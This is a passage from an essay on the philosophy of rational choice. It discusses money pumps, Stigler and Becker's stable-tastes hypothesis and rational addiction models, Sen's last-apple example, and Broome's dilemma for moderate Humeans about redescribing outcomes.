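She is worse off by her own standards, since she would rather have Mill and the money than Mill without it. But the argument works only if she wants money, or something else she can hand over in small amounts. If she wanted to be poor, losing money to the broker would make her better off by her own standards.

She must also be willing to pay some further sum for a site she prefers, however much she has already paid. But that sum could start at $500 and halve with each exchange, so the broker could go on forever without collecting more than $1,000. And she must consider each offer without looking ahead, because if she foresaw all three exchanges, she might refuse the first and keep both her money and her circular preferences.

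The argument needs still more assumptions to establish full transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. A man who can't taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but he much prefers the first cup to the last. A dealer can make money from him only if he first agrees to 999 swaps he is indifferent to, which he could decline. After those swaps, he will pay to get the unsweetened cup back.

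These gaps make the money pump less decisive than it looks, and a simpler objection to circular preferences seems to me stronger. The planner has to build somewhere, but whichever of the three sites she picks, she prefers another, so her preferences can't guide her choice. This argument doesn't depend on a broker, but it applies only to circular preferences. It doesn't apply to the coffee drinker when he has all thousand cups to choose from, because he can take the first.

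Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit than circular ones. Suppose instead that the planner has no preference between Hill, which is quiet, and Station, which is easy to reach, and still has none when Hill comes with $500. If she were indifferent between the two, the extra $500 would make her prefer Hill. She holds Hill and the $500. A broker offers her Station in exchange for Hill and the money, and then offers Hill in exchange for Station. If she accepts both offers, she has lost $500.

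But she didn't prefer what she got in either exchange, so her preferences didn't make her accept. She can also protect herself with a rule against accepting anything worse than what she has already given up. Having traded away Hill plus $500, she would turn down Hill alone. The rule blocks this pump, but its drawback is that her choices now depend on what she used to own as well as on what is on offer. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, cite earlier work by Robin Cubitt and Sugden for the point that people whose preferences are not complete and transitive are not necessarily open to money pumps.

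Gaps of this kind are common and often harmless. Thoma imagines someone who has lived in Germany all her life and has no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming, because the question never occurred to her. A person who likes one of five options best doesn't need to rank the other four. Many decision theorists therefore require only that an agent could fill the gaps without violating the other axioms. Such an agent usually has many utility functions, one for each way of filling the gaps. Some gaps may be impossible to fill because the values involved are incommensurable.

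### Can an agent reason her way to consistency?

Savage said he would mainly use his axioms "to police my own decision for consistency". This assumes that someone who finds her preferences inconsistent can correct them by reasoning. Dietrich and colleagues test that assumption in a formal model based on the work of the philosopher John Broome, who understands reasoning as a conscious process in which some of a person's attitudes lead her, by a rule, to form a new one. The model represents a person as a set of attitudes, and each step of reasoning adds one.

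Requirements of rationality can be sorted by their form into closedness, consistency and completeness requirements. A closedness requirement says that if you have certain attitudes, you must also have a certain other one. Transitivity, for example, requires that if you prefer Hill to Mill and Mill to Station, you prefer Hill to Station. A consistency requirement forbids having certain attitudes together, such as preferring Hill to Station and Station to Hill. A completeness requirement says that you must have at least one attitude from a list. For example, you must prefer Hill to Station, prefer Station to Hill, or be indifferent between them.

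Reasoning can bring a person to meet all the closedness requirements of any theory of rationality, without making a consistent person inconsistent. But it cannot guarantee that a person will meet any consistency requirement. Someone who breaks such a requirement must drop at least one attitude to meet it, and reasoning in this model only adds attitudes. When the planner with circular preferences applies transitivity to Hill over Mill and Mill over Station, she comes to prefer Hill to Station. But she still prefers Station to Hill, so she now has a direct contradiction as well as a cycle.

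A rule that guarantees completeness can make an agent's preferences inconsistent. The planner could fill the gap by adopting the rule of always coming to prefer Hill to Station. But if she already prefers Station to Mill and Mill to Hill, the rule would create a cycle. Dietrich and colleagues prove that no way of reasoning that preserves consistency can guarantee that a person meets a completeness requirement if each attitude on the list could clash with others she might consistently have, as nearly all attitudes could.

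Both negative results depend on Broome's view that we cannot reason from or to the absence of an attitude. Many theories of belief revision imply that this view is wrong, in which case the difficulty disappears. Even if Broome is right, the planner can still conclude that she ought to stop preferring Station to Hill. The preference may then fade, but reasoning alone won't have removed it. The axioms also don't determine which preference she should give up, since dropping any one of the three would break the cycle.

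## Can stable and shared tastes explain behaviour?

The axioms of utility theory apply to the preferences an agent has at one time. If the hospital planner prefers Hill to Station on Monday and Station to Hill on Friday, she hasn't violated the axioms, because she may have changed her mind. So an economist who wants to predict behaviour needs a further assumption about how preferences change over time and differ between people. Robbins left such matters to psychologists. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed instead that tastes hardly change or differ.

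"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" means that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take this as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be about tastes, since neither side can reason the other out of them. On this reading, we can punish a man for acting on a taste for arson, but we can't argue him out of it. This is the neutrality about ends that Robbins and Mises defended.

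Stigler and Becker take the maxim to mean that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When two people behave differently, the usual view lets economists attribute this to tastes and leave the problem to psychologists, whereas on Stigler and Becker's view they have to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes.

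This goes well beyond thin rationality, which allows the hospital planner and the man who wants to ruin his rival to have different final ends. Stigler and Becker would have to look for an end the two share. It might be social distinction, if founding a hospital is her easiest way to get it and destroying a competitor is his. They still wouldn't call either plan more rational.

They admit that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly, and they list things it doesn't yet explain, such as inflation. They want economists to judge the two views by their "comparative analytical productivities", that is, to choose the one that leads to more useful results.

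### What households produce

Ordinary prices and incomes don't explain everything people buy. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of how economists deal with unstable preferences, Jacobs (2016) points out that nobody would be surprised if someone's choice between ice cream and winter boots changed from January to July, even if prices and income stayed the same.

Stigler and Becker can handle this case with a theory of household production. In this theory, people don't want boots for their own sake. They want warm, dry feet, and boots help to produce them in January but are little use in July. A household gets utility from "commodities", Z₁ to Zₘ, that it makes for itself:

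U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ)

Here Xᵢ stands for the goods the household buys to make commodity i, tᵢ for the time it spends, S for its members' skills, and Yᵢ for anything else that affects production, such as the season. A good dinner, for example, takes ingredients, an hour in the kitchen and some ability to cook.

No shop sells these commodities, so they have no market price. But each has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit, including the value of the time. The shadow price of a good dinner is lower for a good cook than for a bad cook who uses the same shops. An economist can therefore say that someone's prices have changed even if every shop price is the same. Income is also defined more broadly, to include the value of the household's time.

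### Learning to enjoy quartets

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. He treated this as a change in the man himself. Stigler and Becker think they can explain more by assuming the man's tastes stay the same.

In their explanation, a listener uses time and skill to produce a commodity, music appreciation. Listening this year increases the listener's skill next year. They call this skill a form of "consumption capital" because it makes later consumption more productive. A more skilled listener gets more appreciation from each hour, so a unit of appreciation takes less time. Its shadow price therefore falls relative to other things, and the listener consumes more of it.

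They write the shadow price at age j as w/MPⱼ − Aⱼ. Here w is the value of an hour, and MPⱼ is the extra appreciation that one more hour yields. Aⱼ is the value of the time that today's appreciation will save in later years by adding to the listener's skill. Aⱼ falls towards zero near the end of life, when few years are left to use the skill.

Suppose an hour is worth $20 to the woman who goes to string quartet recitals she doesn't yet enjoy. As a beginner, she gets one unit of appreciation from each hour of listening, and the skill she gains in that hour will save her $4 worth of time later. A unit therefore costs her $20 − $4 = $16. If she wants four units a week at that price, she listens for four hours.

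Ten years later, an hour of listening gives her two units. The time for one unit now costs $10 and the future saving has shrunk to $1, so the shadow price is $9. If she wants ten units a week at that price, she listens for five hours. She may always have wanted four units at $16 and ten at $9, in which case her tastes haven't changed.

If she wanted only six units at $9, she would listen for three hours, less than she did as a beginner, although she would get more appreciation. Stigler and Becker conclude more generally that skill is more likely to make people spend more time on music if their demand for appreciation responds strongly to its price.

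We can count the hours she spends on quartets, but not the units of appreciation she gets from them. If she goes from four hours to five, the explanation based on skill fits, but so does the simpler explanation that she has grown fonder of quartets.

The model also assumes that she has wanted music appreciation from the start, exactly as much as she does now. Knight thought that people who reflect on their wants are often trying to settle this sort of question. The subtitle of *De gustibus est disputandum* (Emmett, 2006) presents the paper as Knight's reply to Stigler and Becker, but it is a modern imitation. Knight died in 1972, and Emmett thanks a colleague for the idea of imitating his style. For Knight's own view, we have to go back to what he wrote in 1922.

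### Heroin and rational addiction

Stigler and Becker explain heroin use by reversing their account of music. The commodity is euphoria, and consuming it now reduces the user's later "euphoric capital". The same dose then produces less euphoria, so the shadow price of euphoria rises and he consumes less of it.

He may use more heroin even while getting less euphoria. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dose gives him ten units of euphoria at first and five later. If he cuts his euphoria only from ten units to eight, he needs 1.6 doses instead of one. His demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning it doesn't respond much to price. Stigler and Becker say that inelastic demand makes the user addicted, while the common view is that addiction makes demand inelastic.

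They call this addiction "harmful" only because it reduces consumption capital, and they say explicitly that it needn't be unwise. They conclude that a user who has correctly foreseen the consequences is better off than he would be if someone stopped him. This follows from their assumptions, but the argument gives no reason to think that actual users foresee the consequences correctly.

Becker and Murphy (1988) developed the idea into a full model in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They call a person "rational" if he follows a consistent plan to maximize utility over time. Utility at any moment depends on the addictive good c, other goods y, and a stock S left by past consumption of c. In the simplest version, S changes at the rate c − δS, where δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. For a smoker who plans ahead, the full price of a cigarette is its shop price plus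 the value of the future harm to his well-being and earnings.

In this model, a person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. Past smoking makes another cigarette more attractive, but it can also make further damage more costly. He is potentially addicted if the first effect outweighs the second. In a simplified version of the model, this happens when

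(σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss

where σ is the rate at which he discounts the future, α_cs measures how much past consumption raises the value of consuming now, and −α_ss measures how quickly further additions to the stock lose value or do more harm. An impatient person is therefore more easily addicted, because σ is larger.

If the addiction is strong enough, the stock has a threshold. A smoker above it smokes more than enough to replace what fades, so his stock grows and he smokes still more. A smoker below it smokes too little to maintain his stock and eventually stops. This would explain why people tend either to smoke a fair amount or not to smoke at all, and how a divorce or military service could leave someone addicted long after the stress has ended. Becker and Murphy also argue that strong addictions end only when people go "cold turkey", because when an addiction is strong, a cut in current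 consumption has a large effect on later consumption.

Critics complained that such models portray addicts as happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if someone prevented them from consuming the good.

Becker and Murphy's 1988 model keeps tastes stable but lets them differ between people. In 1977 Stigler and Becker said that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply that people don't discount the future at all. They knew of no significant behaviour that time preference had helped to explain. But Becker and Murphy use time preference to explain why alcoholics and drug addicts tend to be oriented towards the present, and joggers and religious people towards the future. They also allow the effects of past consumption to differ from person to person.

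The two papers also disagree about policy. Stigler and Becker expected taxes and the imprisonment of dealers to have a relatively small effect on addicts' use of a harmful good. Becker and Murphy conclude that the more addictive a good is, the more people respond in the long run to a permanent change in its price, and that severe punishments would greatly reduce the demand for heroin. Both papers assume stable tastes, so we can't tell from that assumption alone which prediction to expect.

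### Is milk addictive?

Becker and Murphy's model predicts that a smoker who plans ahead will smoke less now if he learns that cigarettes will cost more next year, because smoking now would make him want more cigarettes when they are expensive. A smoker who ignores the future won't react until the price rises, so this prediction separates the two.

Some evidence suggests that smokers look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was 34% lower eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. This counts against the view that most smokers ignore distant harms, though someone can take a health warning seriously without having a lifelong consumption plan. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others, and that the more addicted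 groups responded more to price in the long run, as the 1988 model predicts.

Economists have usually tested the rational addiction model by checking whether consumption this year is related to consumption last year and next year, after allowing for prices. They take a positive relation to next year's consumption as a sign of planning. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied this test to annual Canadian figures for cigarettes, milk, eggs and oranges. Milk, eggs and oranges appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

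Auld and Grootendorst then simulated data to find out what had gone wrong. They found that the test is likely to detect addiction in any good whose consumption changes slowly from year to year. A country that drinks a lot of milk this year will probably drink a lot next year, whether or not anyone plans it. The test can also go wrong if consumption causes even a small part of the variation in prices. They concluded that such data are often insufficient to tell rational addiction from mere persistence.

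Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, defend the theory by changing the test. They use next year's price in place of next year's consumption. In one set of simulations they generated 1,000 consumption histories for each of 2,000 imaginary people who did no planning, and the new test did not wrongly detect any. They then applied it to the same Canadian data:

| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of this year's price | Effect of next year's price (standard error) |
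|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 (0.120) |

Next year's price has a statistically significant effect only for cigarettes, so only cigarettes pass as rationally addictive. This is a better result for the theory, but it is less clear-cut than it sounds. The estimate for milk is about twice the one for cigarettes, and is not significant because its standard error is more than ten times that for cigarettes. The figures therefore leave open whether milk drinkers plan ahead.

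Even a good test of planning wouldn't tell us whether tastes are stable. Dragone and Raggi describe the model as including "the effect of past choices on current preferences", while Becker and Murphy describe the preferences in it as stable. No consumption data could settle which description is right, because that depends on whether we call the whole function u(y, c, S) a person's preferences, or only the person's ranking of c and y at a given level of S.

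### Do people have the same tastes?

Researchers have also tried to measure preferences directly. The largest effort is the Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk, Anke Becker and colleagues (2018) describe in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. It covers 80,000 people in 76 countries and measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and the tendencies to return favours and retaliate. The researchers checked the survey questions against experiments. They found substantial differences between countries and even larger ones between people in the same country.

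In the working-paper version, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2017) report that these preferences are related to how much people save, what they do in the labour market and how they treat others. This is hard to square with Stigler and Becker's claim that nobody had explained any significant behaviour by assuming that tastes differ. They could reply that people with the same underlying tastes will give different answers if they have had different experiences. Someone who has seen inflation destroy her parents' savings, for example, may have good reason to spend now. The correlations don't rule this out, but the strength of the reply depends on whether its defenders can find such differences in circumstances.

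Income alone doesn't seem to explain differences in willingness to take risks. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog summary of later work by several of the same researchers, reports that wealthier people within a country are often more willing to take risks, but that average willingness is frequently lower in more developed countries. If higher income simply made people more willing to take risks, we would expect the average to be higher in richer countries.

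A field experiment comes closer to testing the 1977 hypothesis itself. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which borrows Stigler and Becker's title, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) used a randomized intervention to change some people's opportunities. They followed participants over time and measured their risk attitudes, competitiveness and confidence. Randomizing matters because people who seek out new opportunities may already have different tastes.

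Attitudes to risk and competitiveness fitted the hypothesis that preferences depend on circumstances in a stable way. Confidence seemed to depend on past experience, but it is at least partly a belief about one's own abilities, and beliefs ought to respond to experience. Participants also differed considerably from one another at any given time. So Dasgupta and colleagues offer some support for stable tastes but not for shared ones.

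In *Preference conformism*, Fatas, Hargreaves Heap and Rojo Arjona (2018) report an experiment that tested whether people's preferences become more alike, while controlling for other reasons people might copy each other. They found evidence that preferences do converge. If that is right, people come to share tastes partly because their tastes aren't stable.

### Can fixed tastes explain anything at all?

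Milton Friedman had argued that economists could take wants as fixed because psychologists study how wants form. Robert Michael and Becker's reason, in 1973, was that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form. Without such a theory, an economist who allows preferences to change can explain any behaviour by saying that they changed.

Jacobs replies that fixed preferences give economists just as much freedom. When someone's behaviour changes, an economist can look for something else that also changed then and add it to the utility function, or, if there is nothing to be found, suppose that something unobservable changed. Jacobs's main example is the human capital in Stigler and Becker's paper. In the illustration above, we chose the woman's one unit of appreciation an hour as a beginner and two units later only to make the story work.

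Stigler and Becker did try to guard against this. They proposed estimating how strongly demand for a commodity responds to its price to tell whether an addiction to it is beneficial or harmful. A strong response would suggest a beneficial addiction, like music, and a weak one a harmful addiction, like heroin. But in Becker and Murphy's model, even harmful addictions can produce a strong response in the long run, so this test no longer distinguishes the two.

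Their better defence is that the search for hidden prices produces predictions that we can't get by saying only that the young are fickle or that tastes in clothes have changed. They suggest that older people change their habits less than young people when economic development changes their surroundings, because they have fewer years to benefit from new skills. For the same reason, people should change their habits less in response to temporary changes than to permanent ones. They also expect fashion to be strongest in goods that other people can see and that don't last long, so there should be more fashion in clothes than in car pistons, and more in furniture than in houses.

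The defence works less well for advertising. Stigler and Becker say that an advertisement for jewellery makes consumers believe, rightly or wrongly, that the jewellery will give them more of something they already want, such as prestige, and that their tastes stay the same. That must be true of some advertisements. But we could redescribe almost any new desire as a new belief about how to satisfy an old one, and they don't say what evidence would show that an advertisement had changed someone's tastes.

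Productive examples are a good reason to look for a difference in prices before assuming a difference in tastes, but looking for differences in tastes can be productive too. Caplan (2003), in *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, argues that explanations based on preferences are empty only if there is no independent evidence of what people prefer. Myers–Briggs is a well-known personality test, which psychologists have largely replaced with one that measures five traits, according to *Notes on Caplan (2003) on Personality Tests and the Five-Factor Model*. One of the five is openness to experience, which tends to be high among people in writing and the arts. A researcher could measure openness in people with the same income and education and predict which of them will take up string quartets, and that prediction could be wrong.

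Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation of "why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart", even from another discipline. Measured differences in temperament might be part of that explanation. Stigler and Becker could count openness as a kind of capital that makes music easier to appreciate, and so still say that everyone has the same tastes. But unless they treated this capital differently from how Caplan treats a preference, they would make the same predictions as he does about who goes to recitals.

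## Can consistency be judged without judging ends?

Economists can often maintain that tastes are stable by redescribing what people consume. Redescribing outcomes can similarly make circular preferences transitive, because the axioms of utility theory constrain how an agent ranks outcomes but don't specify when two outcomes count as the same. Some critics argue that choosing between descriptions requires deciding which differences are worth caring about, and therefore judging ends.

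### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) calls the idea that choices can be internally consistent "essentially confused". He thinks we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent by looking only at the choices. In one of his examples, a dinner guest would like the last apple in the basket but takes nothing because she wants to behave decently. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote this example at length in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*.

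The guest can take nothing (x), take one particular apple (y) or, when there is a second apple, take that one (z). She chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This violates condition α, which says that someone who chooses an option from a set must also choose it from any subset that contains it. If a preference is just a choice, as Samuelson proposed, she prefers y to x and also x to y.

Her choices make sense once we know that she wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one. Taking y leaves an apple for somebody else in one case and empties the basket in the other. If she cared only about eating fruit, the same choices would be a mistake. So two guests can make the same choices and only one of them may be consistent, depending on what each wants.

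The available options can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She could still have tea, but she has learned something about the house from the offer of cocaine.

Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile such cases with the usual theory by adding norms. For each set of options, they list the ones a norm forbids and require only that a person choose the best of the rest. If good manners forbid taking the last apple, a guest who takes nothing hasn't revealed that she would rather have no apple. But the theory takes the norms as given and puts almost no limit on what they can be. If we could make up norms freely, we could make any choices consistent by supposing that a norm forbade whatever the person didn't choose.

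The apple is a much more serious problem for Samuelson than for thin rationality. Elster's thin theory already covers whether an agent's desires fit together and fit the action, so a thin theorist can ask the guest what she wants. The theorist can learn that she wants to be polite without approving of politeness. Learning that she leaves the last apple so that the next guest will take it and look greedy would solve the puzzle equally well.

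### Maurice's holidays

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, has an argument that threatens neutrality more directly. His example is a man called Maurice, who has these preferences:

- He prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him.
- He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him.
- He prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have gone to the mountains.

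He doesn't think choosing Rome over the mountains is cowardly, since going to Rome is a cultured thing to do. His preferences among home (H), Rome (R) and mountaineering (M) form a cycle, H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, but they don't seem irrational.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, removes the cycle with a finer description that splits H into two outcomes, staying home as a coward (Hc) and staying home without being one (Hn). Maurice's preferences are then Hn ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hc, and his least favourite outcome is no longer the same as his favourite.

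But redescribing options in this way can make anyone's choices seem consistent. The hospital planner who paid a broker for a series of swaps that left her where she started can split Mill into "Mill when I could have had Station" and "Mill when I could have had Hill", rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and claim that she was consistent all along.

### Broome's dilemma

Broome's opponent is what he calls a moderate Humean, who thinks that reason requires preferences to be consistent but allows any consistent set of them. This is close to the thin conception. An extreme Humean thinks that reason allows any pattern of preferences whatsoever. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

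1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, although his preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering form a cycle.
3. We can remove the cycle by treating "home after turning down the mountains" as a separate outcome.
4. The same method removes any cycle. If we always allow it, transitivity excludes no pattern of choices.
5. To avoid this, we must say that some differences don't count. We can refuse to treat the outcomes as distinct, or we can require people to be indifferent between them.
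6. Either way, we are saying that it would be irrational to prefer one of these outcomes to the other. A moderate Humean can't say this, because it condemns a preference for its content.
7. So the moderate Humean must give up either consistency as a real constraint or neutrality about ends.

In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that such a person "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

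Broome gives up neutrality. He thinks we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them, and for him this depends on whether the difference makes one outcome better. If it really is cowardly to stay home after turning down the mountains, Maurice is entitled to his distinction.

Filipović finds this test hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We seem to need to know whether Maurice can reasonably treat this as a different outcome before we can decide whether feeling silly makes it worse in the relevant sense.

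We can't use money pumps to settle which description is right. Maurice will pay to exchange the mountains for Rome, and then Rome for home. When the broker offers him the mountains again, staying home becomes cowardly, so he pays to go. Broome says this is like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, because the broker's offer has taken away what Maurice had paid for. Filipović answers that the broker used no knowledge that Maurice lacked. But the broker trades only in trips and doesn't sell Maurice the option of staying home without cowardice, so the pump is evidence of irrationality only if we have already decided that staying home is a single outcome.

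### Regret and fair chances

The same question arises about Allais's lotteries. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the lottery for $2,500 in the second, and no utilities fit both choices if winning nothing is always the same outcome.

But suppose it is worse to win nothing after turning down a certain $2,400. Let winning nothing without regret have a utility of 0, $2,400 a utility of 1, $2,500 a utility of 1.05, and winning nothing with regret a utility of −1. In the first choice, the lottery with one losing ticket has an expected utility of 0.33 × 1.05 + 0.66 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.9965, which is less than the 1 for the certain sum. In the second choice, the 33% chance of $2,500 has an expected utility of 0.3465 and the 34% chance of $2,400 has 0.34, so someone who takes the certain sum in the first choice and the 33% chance in the second maximizes expected utility both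 times.

According to Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Savage violated his own theory when he first considered Allais's choices, and then convinced himself that he had made an error. But if he would have minded enough the regret of winning nothing after turning down a sure prize, his first choices were not an error.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar problem about fairness. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob, but would rather toss a coin than choose either patient herself. If each outcome has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the independence axiom requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a patient herself. She can avoid this conflict with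 the axiom by counting "Ann gets the drug after a fair toss" as a better outcome than "Ann gets the drug because I picked her".

Most of us would probably accept the doctor's redescription more readily than the gambler's because fairness seems better to care about than avoiding regret, which is a judgment about ends. If the doctor instead preferred the toss because she enjoyed gambling with her patients' lives, redescribing the outcomes would make her just as consistent.

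### Can Maurice decide which differences matter?

A Humean can reply that Maurice's own attitudes settle which differences count. In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier proposed a test in which Maurice compares mountaineering with staying home without being a coward (Hn), as he would if the alternative were Rome. Nobody could offer him this choice, because turning down the mountains would make staying home cowardly, but he can still say which he would like more. He prefers Hn to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer Hn to mountaineering. If he doesn't, he is inconsistent even on the finer description.

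Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same cycle for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Nothing suggests that she would ever prefer home to the mountains, so she fails the test, although she seems as rational as Maurice.

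Dreier has a fairly good answer. In her case, Rome is the option that changes with the alternative, so we should ask whether she prefers Rome without homesickness to home, and she presumably does. Mamou anticipates such an amendment and objects that people would have to check a great many imaginary choices before they could claim to be rational. This would make it harder to prove that preferences are consistent, but it doesn't show that Dreier's standard is wrong.

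Mamou prefers a simpler reply. Decision theorists assume that the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about, and only then apply the axioms. Maurice is irrational if home, Rome and mountaineering are all that matter to him, but not if cowardice matters too. Only one of these descriptions can be complete, and decision theory isn't meant to determine which. Mamou therefore rejects step 6, because a Humean who applies the axioms to a given description hasn't taken any position on which descriptions to allow. He thinks we need a separate theory of how to describe decisions.

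Filipović thinks this reply counts too many preferences as consistent. His example is Herb, an investor whose only objective is a higher return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, and Volkswagen shares when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If the descriptions of his options include everything that matters to him, Fiat offered alongside Renault will be a different option from Fiat offered alongside Volkswagen, and his preferences will be transitive.

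I think Herb is a poor example, because a thin theorist can criticize him. If he wants only a higher return, he chooses bad means to his end when he acts on his feelings about which shares appear together. He escapes this criticism only if he cares about the pairings for their own sake and would give up money for them. His preferences are then consistent, though very odd. But anyone who agrees with Hume that a person can care more about a scratched finger than about the end of the world without going against reason has already accepted odder preferences.

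This also answers the charge that transitivity excludes nothing. Although it may exclude no pattern of choices, it still excludes some combinations of choices and attitudes. The planner whose choices form a cycle is inconsistent unless she cares which site she is turning down, and if we asked her, she would probably say that she doesn't. But the Humean can no longer show that she is inconsistent from her choices alone.

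### What sort of attitude is a preference?

This reply assumes that preferences are attitudes people really have. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues against "neo-Humeans", who define a rational choice as one that maximizes expected utility and take utility to measure how strongly the agent prefers things. He considers whether a preference could be a liking, a choice or a judgment of value, and argues that no attitude of the kind neo-Humeans need could be measured by a utility function.

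Likings don't form a single ranking. It isn't irrational to like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. If someone asks what I like all things considered, I have to work out an answer by reasoning, and that answer is more like a choice or a judgment than a liking.

To show the problem with choices, Wedgwood borrows an example from Broome about a person deciding between a career in the army and one in the church. He can't rank them, so he treats both as eligible. Then he learns of a second army post that pays $500 more but is otherwise the same as the first. He now rules out the first army post but still treats the church as eligible. If preferring one option to another means treating it as eligible and the other as not, he now prefers the church to the first army post merely because a third option appeared. A utility function can't represent this, because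 it has to give each option the same utility whatever else is available.

Wedgwood thinks that redescribing the options, as we did for Maurice, would undermine the representation theorem. The proof assumes that the same outcome can appear in every possible lottery. But "the first army post when a better-paid one is available" can't be a prize in a lottery if no better-paid post is available. The gambler's "nothing after turning down a certain $2,400" has the same problem. So even if redescription saves transitivity, we may lose the proof that a utility function exists.

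Wedgwood suggests that if a preference is a judgment of value, preferring an option would have to mean expecting more goodness from it, not just believing that it is better. Suppose I am 51% sure that A is better than B by one unit of goodness, and 49% sure that B is better by a hundred. It would be rational to choose B, although I think A is probably better. Preferences based on expected goodness satisfy the coherence axioms, including transitivity and independence. But then the agent is guided by beliefs about goodness, and we no longer need utility to explain what makes a choice rational. We could also ask whether the man who wants to ruin his rival has rational beliefs about what is good, and the theory would then no longer be neutral about ends.

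The argument about choices is less convincing than the argument about likings. The man rules out the first army post because the better-paid one beats it, not because the church does. A Humean could define the man's preferences by what he would choose between two options. On that definition, he prefers the better-paid post to the first one and has no preference between either post and the church, whatever else is available. Wedgwood himself explains how a set of utility functions, rather than a single one, might represent preferences with gaps like this. The definition doesn't help with Maurice, though, because his choices between pairs form the cycle.

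Wedgwood's list of attitudes may also be incomplete. Hausman takes a preference to be a person's overall comparative evaluation of the options. Wedgwood treats this as a judgment of value under another name, because Hausman doesn't make clear how the two differ. They may differ in that a person might rank first an option he believes is worse. The second planner could believe that leaving his rival alone would be better in every way, and still prefer to see him ruined. If this is possible, an overall ranking isn't a belief about goodness, though Humeans still need to say more about what it is.

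### A small breach of neutrality

A Humean could also concede to Broome that reason sometimes requires indifference, but try to limit the concession. She could say, for example, that it is irrational to rank an option differently merely because of what the alternative is. This would count against Herb and the planner who goes in circles, but not against Maurice and the dinner guest, because they care about cowardice and good manners.

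Filipović points out that such a rule is easy to evade. Herb could say he ranks Italian shares below German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This reason isn't just about which shares appear together, so the Humean would need another rule to exclude it, and perhaps another after that.

Filipović prefers to keep the simple descriptions and accept that rationality doesn't always require transitivity. If all three holidays are acceptable to Maurice, he can take the first one anybody offers. This is a good answer to the worry that circular preferences can't guide a choice, because Maurice isn't looking for a holiday he prefers to all the others. Filipović's view preserves neutrality about ends, but gives up the idea that the axioms apply to every rational agent.

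Neutrality survives completely if Maurice's own concerns settle how to describe his options. It doesn't survive completely if the Humean has to forbid some preferences, because even a short list would rule out preferences for their content. But the list would contain preferences like the planner's for "Mill instead of Station" over "Mill instead of Hill", and forbidding these doesn't show that it is irrational to ruin a rival. To show that, Broome would need to argue that we can tell by reason which ends are worth pursuing, and his dilemma doesn't provide that argument.

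## Can action from commitment count as preference maximization?

A thin theorist can say that a dinner guest who leaves the last apple gets what she prefers, since she would rather be polite than have the fruit. The same reply seems available whenever people act on principle. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argued that this reply makes the claim that people are rational less informative. If "preference" means what is good for the person, people often act against their preferences. If it means whatever would explain the person's choice, economists say very little by calling people rational.

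### Edgeworth's egoists

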